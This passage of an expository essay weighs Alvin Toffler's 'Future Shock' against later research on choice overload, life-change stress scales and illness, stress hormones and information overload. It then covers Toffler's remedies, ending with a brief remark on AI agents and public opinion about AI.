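| Banham's Mustang | 145 | 7.2 |
| McLuhan's sports car | 25,000,000 | 24.6 |

The information rises only about 3.4 times. Twenty-five yes-or-no extras produce more than 33 million versions of a car, but a buyer can choose among them with twenty-five short answers. Going from 65 kinds of soap to 200 adds just 1.6 bits of information. Reaction times in the laboratory follow the same pattern. Toffler is right that people respond more slowly when they have more options, but the psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that each doubling of the options adds about the same small delay.

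Bits measure the work of naming an option, though, not of finding the best one. A buyer who wants both speed and low running costs has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and yes-or-no questions can't settle that. Options can also depend on each other, as when a certain engine comes only with certain transmissions, so the buyer can't always choose them one at a time. Comparing every version with every other would take 10,440 comparisons for Banham's Mustang and more than 300 trillion for McLuhan's car. Nobody shops that way, but a buyer afraid of missing the best deal may feel that the search never ends.

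The assumption that all the options are equally likely also matters, because a buyer who arrives with strong preferences has less to decide. If a buyer is already 90 percent sure of wanting one of two engines, that choice takes about half a bit of information instead of one bit.

### Experiments on too much choice

Thirty years after the book, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper tested the idea with jam in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with six exotic jams and sometimes with twenty-four, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who saw six. In another experiment, people chose a chocolate from either six or thirty. Those with thirty enjoyed choosing more but found it more frustrating, and they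 rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with six.

The results became famous and proved hard to repeat. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) describe failed attempts to repeat them with chocolates and jelly beans. They also describe a repeat of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket, which found practically no effect. They then combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, giving 63 comparisons between a small range and a large one. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where positive numbers mean that the larger range did harm. Journals had also been somewhat more likely to publish the experiments that found harm.

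Large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, and the results varied more than chance would easily explain. Several experimenters changed only one condition and kept the rest the same. The figures below are the effects Scheibehenne and colleagues list for four of these experiments.

| Choice | Harder condition | Effect | Easier condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | No ideal chocolate in mind | 0.72 | Ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
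| 6 or 30 pencils | Six features described | 0.81 | One feature described | −0.12 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | Under time pressure | 1.21 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| 10 or 50 jelly beans | Pick one, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 | Decide whether to buy, then pick one | −0.67 |

Some of these groups were small, with twenty-one people in each of the two that tested time pressure, so the exact sizes of the effects mean little. The pattern still fits Toffler's argument surprisingly well. Extra options did harm when people were in a hurry, had no settled preference or had a lot to compare, and these conditions are close to his three demands. Iyengar and Lepper had used exotic jams so that shoppers couldn't just choose an old favourite.

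Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, examined these conditions using 99 observations from 7,202 people. They identified four that matter: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they mean to buy or only to browse. Once they allowed for these, larger ranges did have a significant overall effect. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the average effect can be zero when more choice helps in some cases and harms in others.

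Zhang and Xu (2021) offer a possible explanation for the mixed results in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*. They argue that satisfaction first rises with the number of options, because people are more likely to find something they like, and then falls as effort and regret increase. The peak varies between people and tasks. Suppose the curve is symmetrical and an experimenter compares six jams with twenty-four. If the peak is at ten jams, six will satisfy people more, and if it is at twenty, twenty-four will. If it is at fifteen, the experimenter will find no difference. Zhang and Xu show mathematically that the pattern of conflicting results is likely only if such a peak exists and its position varies. This also explains why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no single curve when they pooled their data.

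Online shops provide a more current test because showing one more product costs them almost nothing. Yet Long and colleagues, whose 2024 study of online recommendations is described in the UCLA Anderson Review, warn retailers against simply adding more products and advise them to test which number earns the most.

### How often people have too much choice

Experimenters decide how many options their volunteers get, so experiments can't show how common overchoice is in ordinary life. Reutskaja and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations*, surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. They asked how many options people had for soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education, how many they would ideally want and how satisfied they were.

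*Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, the researchers' own summary in Behavioral Scientist, reports that people had too few options 51 percent of the time, about the right number 35 percent and too many only 14 percent. People were also more dissatisfied when they had too few options than when they had too many. For American patients the gap was sometimes sixfold. Survey respondents can easily overstate their ideal number of options because they don't have to compare the options they ask for. Even so, the result is a serious problem for Toffler's claim that the people of the future would suffer from a surplus of choice rather than a lack of it.

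The United States was the only country where respondents commonly reported too much choice, mainly for homes and soft drinks. Toffler might have taken this as support, since he thought America was closest to super-industrialism. But Japan is also rich and technologically advanced, and in some areas of life Japanese respondents with more options than they wanted were no less satisfied.

People also protect themselves from overchoice in simple ways, such as taking the first option that is good enough, accepting a default or ruling out everything above a certain price. In one experiment, a larger range lowered satisfaction only when the researchers hadn't sorted the options into categories. Categories make it easier to choose from a menu, roughly as Toffler thought a life style makes it easier to choose clothes.

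Overchoice is most likely when someone with no settled preference has to compare many complicated options in a short time and has no trusted shortcut. Buying detergent rarely fits that description, since people do it often and soon form a habit. Choosing a retirement plan fits much better, and Iyengar and other colleagues found in 2004 that fewer employees joined a plan when their company offered more options. But the evidence on retirement plans is mixed, because companies differ in other ways, and an experiment that offered people either 6 or 63 mutual funds found no effect. These studies also test one decision at a time, whereas Toffler thought the strain builds up over months of hurried and unfamiliar choices.

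## How too much change is said to harm body and mind

Toffler thought such strain builds up because human biology sets limits. He believed people can cope with only a certain range of stimulation, the adaptive range, just as they can survive only within certain temperatures and pressures. He had decent evidence for the lower limit of this range. Men at isolated Antarctic stations, volunteers in sensory deprivation experiments and factory workers with too little to do all performed worse. He admitted there was "less direct data" for the upper limit.

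There must be a limit to how much people can take in, since nobody can follow ten conversations at once. Toffler had the harder task of showing that everyday change in rich countries pushes large numbers of people past their limits, and that the change itself does the damage rather than danger, grief or overwork. He called the limits "discoverable" but never said where they lie.

### Life-change scores and illness

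Toffler's main evidence came from Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who in 1967 published a way to score how much change a person had been through. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that Holmes and Rahe asked 394 people to rate 42 events by how much readjustment each required compared with marriage, which was set at 500. They then divided the average ratings by ten, which gave marriage 50 life-change units, the death of a spouse 100, moving house 20 and a vacation 13. Someone who married, moved and took a vacation in the same year would score 83.

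Rahe and the Navy physician Ransom Arthur gave a questionnaire of this kind to 3,000 men on three cruisers about to leave San Diego for six months at sea. It asked about the previous year's deaths, debts, promotions, quarrels and traffic tickets. Shortly before the ships returned, researchers examined the medical records. The tenth of the men with the most life change had suffered one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least. The design was good because the sailors reported their changes before the voyage, so they couldn't exaggerate them later to explain an illness.

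The contrast makes the link sound stronger than it is. In *Life Change and Illness Studies*, Rahe and Arthur (1978) put the correlation between life change and later illness reports in their Navy studies at only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Life change therefore accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation in illness, which is the square of the correlation.

Both results can be true. On a bell curve, people in the top tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.12, their expected illness is 0.21 standard deviations above average, and that of the bottom tenth is 0.21 below. Suppose the standard deviation is as large as the average amount of illness, which is plausible when a few men fall ill often and many never do. The top tenth then has about one and a half times as much illness as the bottom tenth:

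1.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.5

Comparing the extremes leaves out the 80 percent of the crew in between, whose scores say very little about who will fall ill.

The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.12, because sick-bay records reflect who sought treatment as well as who was ill. Rahe and Arthur found that younger men and those who disliked their jobs visited sick bay more often than expected. They also cite a study that found a correlation of about 0.35 when researchers examined everyone on a schedule. But Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, put the usual range at 0.20 to 0.30, which leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening had reached the same conclusion in *Science* in 1976.

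Some studies found an even weaker link. Schless, Teichman and colleagues (1977), in *Life events and illness*, followed 87 medical students for three years and found no significant association overall, although students who reported more events did report more illnesses. Kiecolt-Glaser and Glaser note that researchers who check objectively for organic disease usually find it in only a minority of people. Toffler's statement that the correlation had held "in every case" was premature.

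### Change or misfortune?

Even a weak link between change and illness would matter if change itself caused the illness, because a small effect on each person can add up to a lot of illness across a country. Holmes and Rahe gave an event points whether or not people welcomed it, and Toffler's argument depends on their being right to do so. If only unhappy events make people ill, the research shows that misfortune harms health and gives no reason to oppose rapid progress.

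The evidence mostly links psychological distress to misfortune rather than to change itself. Johnson and Sarason describe a study by Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer, who scored good and bad changes separately. Only the bad changes were associated with depression, tension, paranoia and suicidal tendencies. Rahe and Arthur replied that bad events may demand more change than good ones. That is possible, but *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* (2015) gives a good counterexample. Betrayal in a close relationship is among the most damaging events, yet it may change nothing practical at first.

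A later study by Scully and colleagues, summarised by Wallace and colleagues, gives Toffler some support. It found that the full list of events accounted for more of people's stress symptoms than the undesirable events alone. But the full list includes changes in sleeping and eating, which can themselves be symptoms, so people who lose sleep will score higher for both events and symptoms even if change has done them no harm. The psychiatrist R. W. Hudgens thought that as many as 29 of the 42 items on the original questionnaire might be symptoms in this way.

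Sheldon Cohen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 1998 by giving 276 healthy volunteers a cold virus. Those with serious troubles that had lasted a month or more, mainly a lack of work or conflict with family and friends, were much more likely to develop a cold, but those with severe, shorter-lived troubles were not. This fits badly with the theory that too much change causes illness, because a long spell out of work is hard but involves very little change.

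Toffler even applied his theory to bereavement. British researchers had found that the death rate among widowers rose by about 40 percent in the first six months, and he suggested that the many changes that follow a wife's death, rather than grief, might be the cause. Widowers experience grief and these changes at the same time, so the figure can't separate their effects.

The 2023 update of the scale, based on ratings by 540 mostly British adults, gives most events more points than before.

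| Event | Points in 1967 | Points in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 100 | 87 |
| Divorce | 73 | 68 |
| Pregnancy | 40 | 65 |
| Moving house | 20 | 43 |
| Vacation | 13 | 20 |

Both groups rated every event against marriage, which was fixed at 50 points. Many couples now live together before they marry. If marriage has become a smaller upheaval as a result, other events could get higher ratings even if people find change no harder than before.

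The averages also hide wide disagreement. For 38 of the 43 events, individual ratings ranged from 0 to 100. Toffler had stressed that people agree on which changes hit hardest, but Chiriboga (2025), in *Historical Perspectives on the Evolution of Stressor Research*, calls this an "erroneous assumption". The weights may not matter much. In the Navy studies, counting a man's life changes gave almost the same ranking as adding up the points. Among 687 men on an aircraft carrier sent to Vietnam, the original weights did not predict illness.

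### Novelty and the stress hormones

To explain how change could make people ill, Toffler began with the orientation response, the body's brief reaction to anything new. The pupils dilate, the muscles tense, the palms sweat and brain waves change. He wrote that this happens thousands of times a day, that even a new joke can set it off, and that each response uses some of the body's energy. The psychologist Ardie Lubin called it "a helluva load to put on the body".

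The Soviet scientist E. N. Sokolov proposed that the brain stores a model of what it has sensed, and that the response occurs when something doesn't fit the model. Toffler described this theory but neglected an important consequence. As a stimulus repeats, the brain adds it to the model and the response fades, which is why people stop noticing a ticking clock. Lasting harm would therefore require a constant supply of new stimuli.

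Toffler also wrote that the orientation response prepares the body for "fight or flight", but physiologists usually distinguish it from the defensive response to a threat. The heart tends to slow for a few seconds when someone notices something new, and to speed up when someone feels threatened. Toffler cited no study in which ordinary orienting had damaged anyone's tissues.

For longer demands, such as a sick child or an overbearing boss, Toffler described a slower hormonal reaction. The pituitary gland releases the hormone ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands produce corticosteroids. These raise blood pressure and turn fat and protein into energy. His evidence includes an experiment in Stockholm by Lennart Levi, who showed young office workers a different film on each of four nights and measured adrenaline and related hormones in their urine. The hormones rose during a war film, a comedy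 and a thriller, and fell during a bland travelogue.

The travelogue was a new film too, yet it calmed the women, which suggests that emotion rather than novelty was the cause. The comedy result supports Toffler's argument slightly, because it shows that pleasant excitement can raise the same hormones as fear, but the women who laughed at the film did not have to adapt to anything.

Novelty can still make a stressful situation worse. In 1995 Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues had twenty men give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience on five separate days. The stress hormone cortisol rose much less after the first day in thirteen of the men, but kept rising sharply each time in the other seven. This fits Toffler's remark that some people tolerate more novelty than others, and shows how quickly most people get used to an unpleasant task.

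The body's response also depends on how a person sees a demand. Rahe and Arthur describe Navy trainees whose uric acid rose when they saw their training as a new and slightly frightening challenge they could meet. When they saw it as a burden and expected to fail, their cholesterol rose instead. The idea that repeated stress reactions wear the body down has held up well, and researchers now call the accumulated wear "allostatic load". But Toffler didn't show that the pace of social change triggers those reactions in most people.

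### Soldiers, tornado victims and travellers

For evidence about the mind, Toffler relies on comparisons with extreme situations. During the Second World War, a soldier with the Chindits, a British-led force behind Japanese lines in Burma, fell asleep under machine-gun fire. Army doctors saw so much of this apathy that they named it Long Range Penetration Strain. After a tornado hit Waco, Texas, in 1953, a girl climbed through the broken window of a music shop, calmly bought a record and left. Travellers in unfamiliar countries become tired, anxious and withdrawn. Toffler saw confusion turn to irritability and then apathy in all three cases, and concluded that the cause was too much stimulation.

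Danger and exhaustion explain the soldiers' breakdowns at least as well as unfamiliarity does. The Chindits marched for months on short rations, many of them with malaria or dysentery. Roy Swank, whose work on combat casualties Toffler cites, reported with Walter Marchand in 1946 that infantrymen in Normandy fought better after about a week, once they had learned which sounds meant danger. They began to break down after about a month of continuous fighting. If unfamiliarity had been the main cause, the first days should have been the worst.

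The tornado victims had lost homes, neighbours and relatives. Most disaster survivors don't behave like the girl in the music shop. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, sociologists who had studied disasters for years, reported in 1972 that panic is rare and that a dazed state, where it occurs, soon passes. Neighbours usually start looking for the injured before officials arrive. Toffler's claim that disasters often reduce people to "total confusion and mindlessness" makes an uncommon reaction sound typical.

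The travellers are Toffler's best case because, unlike the soldiers, they were not under fire. Colleen Ward and colleagues followed Japanese students in New Zealand and found in 1998 that they felt worst soon after arrival, when almost everything was new. This supports a link between novelty and distress, but the students were also lonely and far from home, and they generally felt better as the months passed.

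### Information overload

Toffler's account of overload starts from experiments on "channel capacity", the amount of information a person can take in and act on in a given time. He asks readers to imagine a factory worker who must press a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. The worker makes more mistakes if the belt speeds up, or if the task becomes looking for a sequence of colours and choosing between several buttons. In real experiments of this kind, people always reached a speed at which they could no longer keep up.

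Toffler then compares overloaded people to people with schizophrenia, citing the researcher James G. Miller. Miller described tests in which ordinary people had to associate words under time pressure. Their mistakes looked more like those of people with schizophrenia than the mistakes of people who worked at their own pace did. Miller suggested that schizophrenia might reduce a person's capacity to process information, so that normal speeds feel too fast.

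Miller suggested that illness could lead to overload, whereas Toffler wanted to know whether overload could cause mental illness. Similar mistakes don't prove a similar cause. A healthy person who reads too quickly may make the same errors as someone with poor eyesight, without having damaged their eyes.

Migration offers a rough test of Toffler's claim, because few people face more novelty than immigrants. In 2005 Elizabeth Cantor-Graae and Jean-Paul Selten combined the available studies and found that immigrants were about 2.7 times as likely as other people to develop schizophrenia, and immigrants' children about 4.5 times as likely. The first figure fits Toffler's claim, but the children had grown up in the new country, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain their higher risk. Many researchers suspect discrimination and exclusion.

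The evidence that overload causes ordinary stress is better. Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. They reported in 2015 that people felt less stressed in the restricted week. This is a modest effect of interruptions, and much milder than psychosis.

### Four kinds of victim

Toffler thought that sensory and information overload, together with the strain of deciding, produced four common types of victim.

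- The Denier refuses to accept that anything important has changed, and likes to say that young people were always rebellious.
- The Specialist keeps up with change in one field and ignores the rest, like a doctor who adopts every new treatment but won't hear of social reform.
- The Reversionist clings to old routines. Toffler put supporters of Barry Goldwater and George Wallace here, along with young radicals who admired rural communes.
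- The Super-Simplifier seizes on one idea that seems to explain everything, or on one act that pushes every other problem aside. Toffler's examples include drug addiction, terrorism and teenage pregnancy.

The types are recognisable, but they cover so much behaviour that almost anyone can fit one. John McCarthy, who thought daily life had changed slowly since 1940, would count as a Denier, and so as a victim of future shock, for disagreeing with the theory. To diagnose future shock fairly, Toffler would need a way to identify it that doesn't depend on people's opinions. He could, for instance, have checked whether people with many recent life changes were more likely to deny that society was changing.

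Many of the symptoms also had more direct causes than rapid change. The troubled student Toffler describes was uncertain about the draft, during a war that was killing thousands of young Americans. Some symptoms have since become less common. Births per 1,000 American teenage girls fell from about 68 in 1970 to about 13 in 2023. Better contraception explains part of the fall, but it is still hard to reconcile with a sickness that was supposed to spread.

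### Toffler's remedies

Toffler rejected any moratorium on change, which he called "moral lunacy" because some social reforms were long overdue. He wanted people to regulate change instead, beginning with their own lives. His main advice was to keep "stability zones", parts of life that stay the same while others change. One man he knew had been through several affairs, a divorce and a remarriage in a short time, but had kept the same job for ten years and drove a seven-year-old car. Toffler also suggested spacing out big changes. For example, a recent widow might wait before selling her house.

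This advice is sensible, though it may work for a different reason. Rahe and Arthur stress that people find events less burdensome when they have others to turn to. A long marriage can protect someone because a husband or wife helps, rather than because the marriage stays the same. An old car or a miserable marriage can be just as stable without providing that help.

Toffler also made proposals that would need organisation, such as temporary groups for people going through the same transition, such as divorce or retirement. Volunteers who had been through it would advise them. Support groups are now common. He also wanted "enclaves of the past", which have not become common. These would be subsidised communities without daily newspapers, where people could live at a slower pace for weeks or years.

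Toffler thought schools still used bells, assigned seats and obedience to train children for factory life. He wanted every school to have a council of the future to work out which skills pupils would need, and he recommended science fiction as practice in thinking ahead. He quoted the psychologist Herbert Gerjuoy's prediction that the illiterate of the future would be people who had not learned how to learn. Later writers often credit a version of this line to Toffler.

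Toffler proposed testing major inventions before they spread. Investigators would examine an invention's physical side effects, its effects on society and values, and whether it would speed up further change. A "technology ombudsman" would look into public complaints. In 1972 Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised on such matters but had no power to block anything. Congress cut its funding in 1995.

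The question about acceleration is probably the hardest to answer. Toffler describes OLIVER, a proposed computer assistant that would pay its owner's rent, order flowers for birthdays and eventually learn the owner's values well enough to make larger decisions. Today's AI agents can already do much of this. They spare people many small choices, but the industry that makes them keeps producing new things to adapt to.

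Toffler expected a political backlash against technology to grow as more people suffered from future shock. But people can object to a pace of change that hasn't harmed their health. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults held that view. Someone in good health can hold it because they worry about jobs or safety. Public disapproval can also be a good reason to slow a technology down, even if the technology makes no one ill.

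Toffler's final proposal, "anticipatory democracy", would give the public a way to act on such views. He distrusted planning by experts alone and wanted ordinary people to debate long-term goals in town and neighbourhood assemblies. Washington State tried something similar in the mid-1970s, when its Alternatives for Washington programme asked tens of thousands of residents what sort of future they wanted. But the proposal conflicts somewhat with Toffler's diagnosis, because it would give more decisions to people who already face too many unfamiliar ones.
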